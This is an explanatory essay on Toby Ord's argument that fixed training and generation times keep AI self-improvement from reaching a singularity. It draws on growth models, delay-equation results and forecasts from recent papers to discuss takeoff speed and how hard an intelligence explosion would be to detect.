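Ord finds this pattern plausible and divides it into phases. At first, research by people alone produces exponential growth. Automation then shortens the rounds, and growth speeds up until the rounds reach their minimum length. Growth is then exponential again, at a much higher rate, until ability approaches a ceiling and levels off along an S-curve.

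According to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, Anthropic reported that by August 2026 AI systems completed 26% of the company's internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. But a company can automate much of its research without shortening the training runs between one model and the next.

The minimum time per round matters less if the ceiling is low. In the example, suppose x cannot rise much above a million. It reaches a million in year 8.8 with no minimum and in year 9.2 with a minimum of three months. The ceiling ends the explosion at almost the same time in both cases, and neither reaches a singularity.

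Fast exponential growth also requires every round to bring the same percentage gain. If a more capable machine makes a larger percentage improvement, as in the rule x + x², growth stays faster than exponential even after the rounds stop getting shorter.

The weakest part of Ord's case is the minimum time for each round, which he argues for but does not measure. It seems very likely that some minimum exists, and that is enough for the argument against a singularity. But any practical forecast depends on how long the minimum is. If x doubles in every round, a minimum of one day would still allow it to grow about a thousandfold every ten days, while a minimum of one year would allow it only to double each year.

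### How long a round takes

The length of a round matters just as much in nuclear physics, from which Turing and Good drew their comparisons. If each fission causes 1.0006 further fissions on average, activity in a reactor doubles in about 1,155 generations. That takes two minutes if a generation lasts a tenth of a second, and 96 years if it lasts a month. For this reason, the forum post *Why AI may not foom* ("foom" is slang for sudden self-improvement) argues that the comparison with a chain reaction is little help in predicting how quickly an AI might improve.

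Ord gives rough durations for three kinds of improvement to AI:

- Decades for a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest patterns on chips.
- Months for better pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of data.
- Seconds for a better scaffold, the software around a model that organises its work and gives it tools.

Ord expects the fastest loops, which take seconds, to run out of improvements quickly, because there is a limit to how much a scaffold can get out of one model. If the best possible scaffold doubles what the model can do, a few minutes of redesign may achieve that, and further progress then has to wait for a new model.

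Training is therefore probably the most important delay for software. Forethought answered this objection in 2025 by pointing out that better algorithms have made training more efficient in the past, so training runs could keep getting shorter. Suppose the first run takes three months. If each generation trains 10% faster than the last, infinitely many generations fit into 33 months. If each generation instead adds a fixed tenth of the original speed, only 19 are complete by month 33, and the number stays finite at every later date. Eth and Davidson did not suggest that such improvements could continue forever.

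If training takes half as much computing as before, a company can train the same model in half the time, or a better, more demanding one in the same time. The largest models have kept growing, which suggests that companies often choose the better model. The explosion then depends on larger gains per round, which can't produce a singularity unless the rounds also get shorter.

Some parts of a round may even get longer. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of research on self-improving AI, notes that a larger gain in one generation need not shorten the next, and lists the rising cost of validation among the possible constraints on growth. Checking that a more capable model really is better and safe to use could take longer than checking its predecessor.

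Overlapping projects make generation times hard to observe. Suppose a company starts training a model every month and each takes six months. It releases a new model monthly, but a model released today can only influence the training of models released at least six months from now. The generation time is therefore six months, but an outsider counting releases would estimate one month. Ord suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, particularly for the main stages of training, which would provide figures for the weakest part of his own argument.

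### Which scale to use

Generation time is much easier to define than intelligence, because it is a length of time. People who agree on which of two machines is more intelligent might still disagree about whether it is 10% or ten times more intelligent. For example, the same progress in chess can be a straight line when measured by ratings and an exponential when measured by the odds of winning, and both scales are valid.

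Taking the logarithm of a measure turns a double exponential into an exponential and an exponential into a straight line. Whether progress counts as faster than exponential therefore depends on the scale. A singularity remains after this change, because the logarithm of a quantity that grows without limit also grows without limit. For example, the hyperbola 10/(10 − t) and its logarithm both become infinite at t = 10 years. But the logarithm to base 10 is still only 8.5 one second earlier, so it gives little warning of the singularity.

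Other changes of scale can remove an infinity altogether. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole contained an infinity at the event horizon, the black hole's boundary, and physicists took decades to establish that it came only from the choice of coordinates. Similarly, perfect reliability means an infinite mean time between failures, but measured as a percentage it is 100%.

Ord applies this point to METR's measure of task length. An infinite result would mean that a system was perfectly reliable on tasks like those in the test, the longest of which take people about 16 hours. The system might still learn slowly from experience or lack originality. Ord also doubts that rising values on this measure would make generation times collapse, because the measure is a duration, not a speed.

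Ord has a similar reservation about the software models that lead to the r > 1 threshold. These models track growth in the efficiency of AI systems, so the amount of research labour explodes, but not its intelligence. Unlimited labour of today's kind might still do badly in fields where results can't be scored automatically, since much recent progress came from training on tasks with checkable answers. But machines could also use their labour to become more intelligent, so he regards these models as something of a lower bound.

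### Delays in later models

The first researchers to respond to Ord in print accept his point and build on it. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) refers readers to his paper for the effect of the time between rounds. Its co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

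Their forecast, according to 董's Chinese news report on the paper, *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, is that full automation could make AI progress ten times faster within about a year and a half. A year's progress would then take about five weeks. In a power-law model without delays, progress becomes ten times faster when nine tenths of the time until growth becomes infinite has passed. Infinite growth would then be only two months away, too soon for a three-month training run to finish first. The equation must have stopped describing such a company by then, and probably well before.

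Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, added a delay to the same equation. Research labour depends on AI's efficiency a fixed time ago, while the difficulty of finding new ideas depends on its current efficiency. They proved that any fixed delay prevents a singularity, whatever the value of r. During the first delay period, the labour supply depends only on efficiency values that are already known, so efficiency stays finite. The efficiency values from that period then determine the labour supply in the next, so efficiency stays finite there too, and the same reasoning applies to every later period.

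When r is above 1, the logarithm of efficiency is eventually multiplied by r in each delay period, so efficiency grows double-exponentially. With a three-month delay and an r of 1.386, the logarithm doubles about every 6.4 months. Efficiency would then go from 100 times its starting value to 10,000 times in one doubling, and to 100 million times in the next.

It takes a while to reach that pace. With Li and colleagues' illustrative numbers, efficiency without a delay rises 26-fold in the first year and becomes infinite in the seventeenth month. Solving their equation with the three-month delay and constant efficiency before the start gives a rise of about fivefold in the first year and about 50-fold in two years. The delay matters far more here than in the earlier table because three months is nearly a fifth of the time efficiency would take to become infinite without a delay, instead of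 a fortieth.

Li and colleagues note that their proof does not apply if part of the feedback has no delay. The remaining disagreement is therefore about whether improvements that take effect almost at once, such as better scaffolds, could sustain growth by themselves. If they could, training time would not prevent a singularity. Ord reasonably expects such improvements to run out soon, but nobody seems to have measured how much growth they can sustain.

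Their paper also shows that rounds of improvement might give little warning. In a separate model, without the fixed delay, improvements arrive at random and come faster as ability rises. If each improvement doubles ability and the first takes 4.5 months on average, ability takes 19 months on average to become infinite. By chance alone, there is a 5% probability that this takes less than 9.7 months and a 5% probability that it takes more than 31.9 months.

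An ideal observer who saw every improvement and knew both the starting rate and the size of the possible acceleration would need nine improvements to distinguish this process from steady growth with an error rate of at most 5%. By then, an average of 1.7 months would remain. If progress came in steps of 1% instead, the observer could decide after about 6.6 months, with ten months left.

Real observers see much less than that. A 2026 workshop report by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concluded that an intelligence explosion may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance. Experts disagree about how AI research works, so they can interpret the same new data as consistent with different expectations.

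Ord told the podcast host Rob Wiblin in July 2026 that self-improvement probably won't set off an intelligence explosion. But he doesn't think the absence of a singularity guarantees safety. If AI made research ten times faster without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring a decade of progress at the old rate. If the rounds couldn't also get shorter, each model would have to be a larger advance on the last. With a new model every three months, each would bring two and a half years of progress at the old rate, and people would have no chance to learn from the models that would otherwise have come in between.
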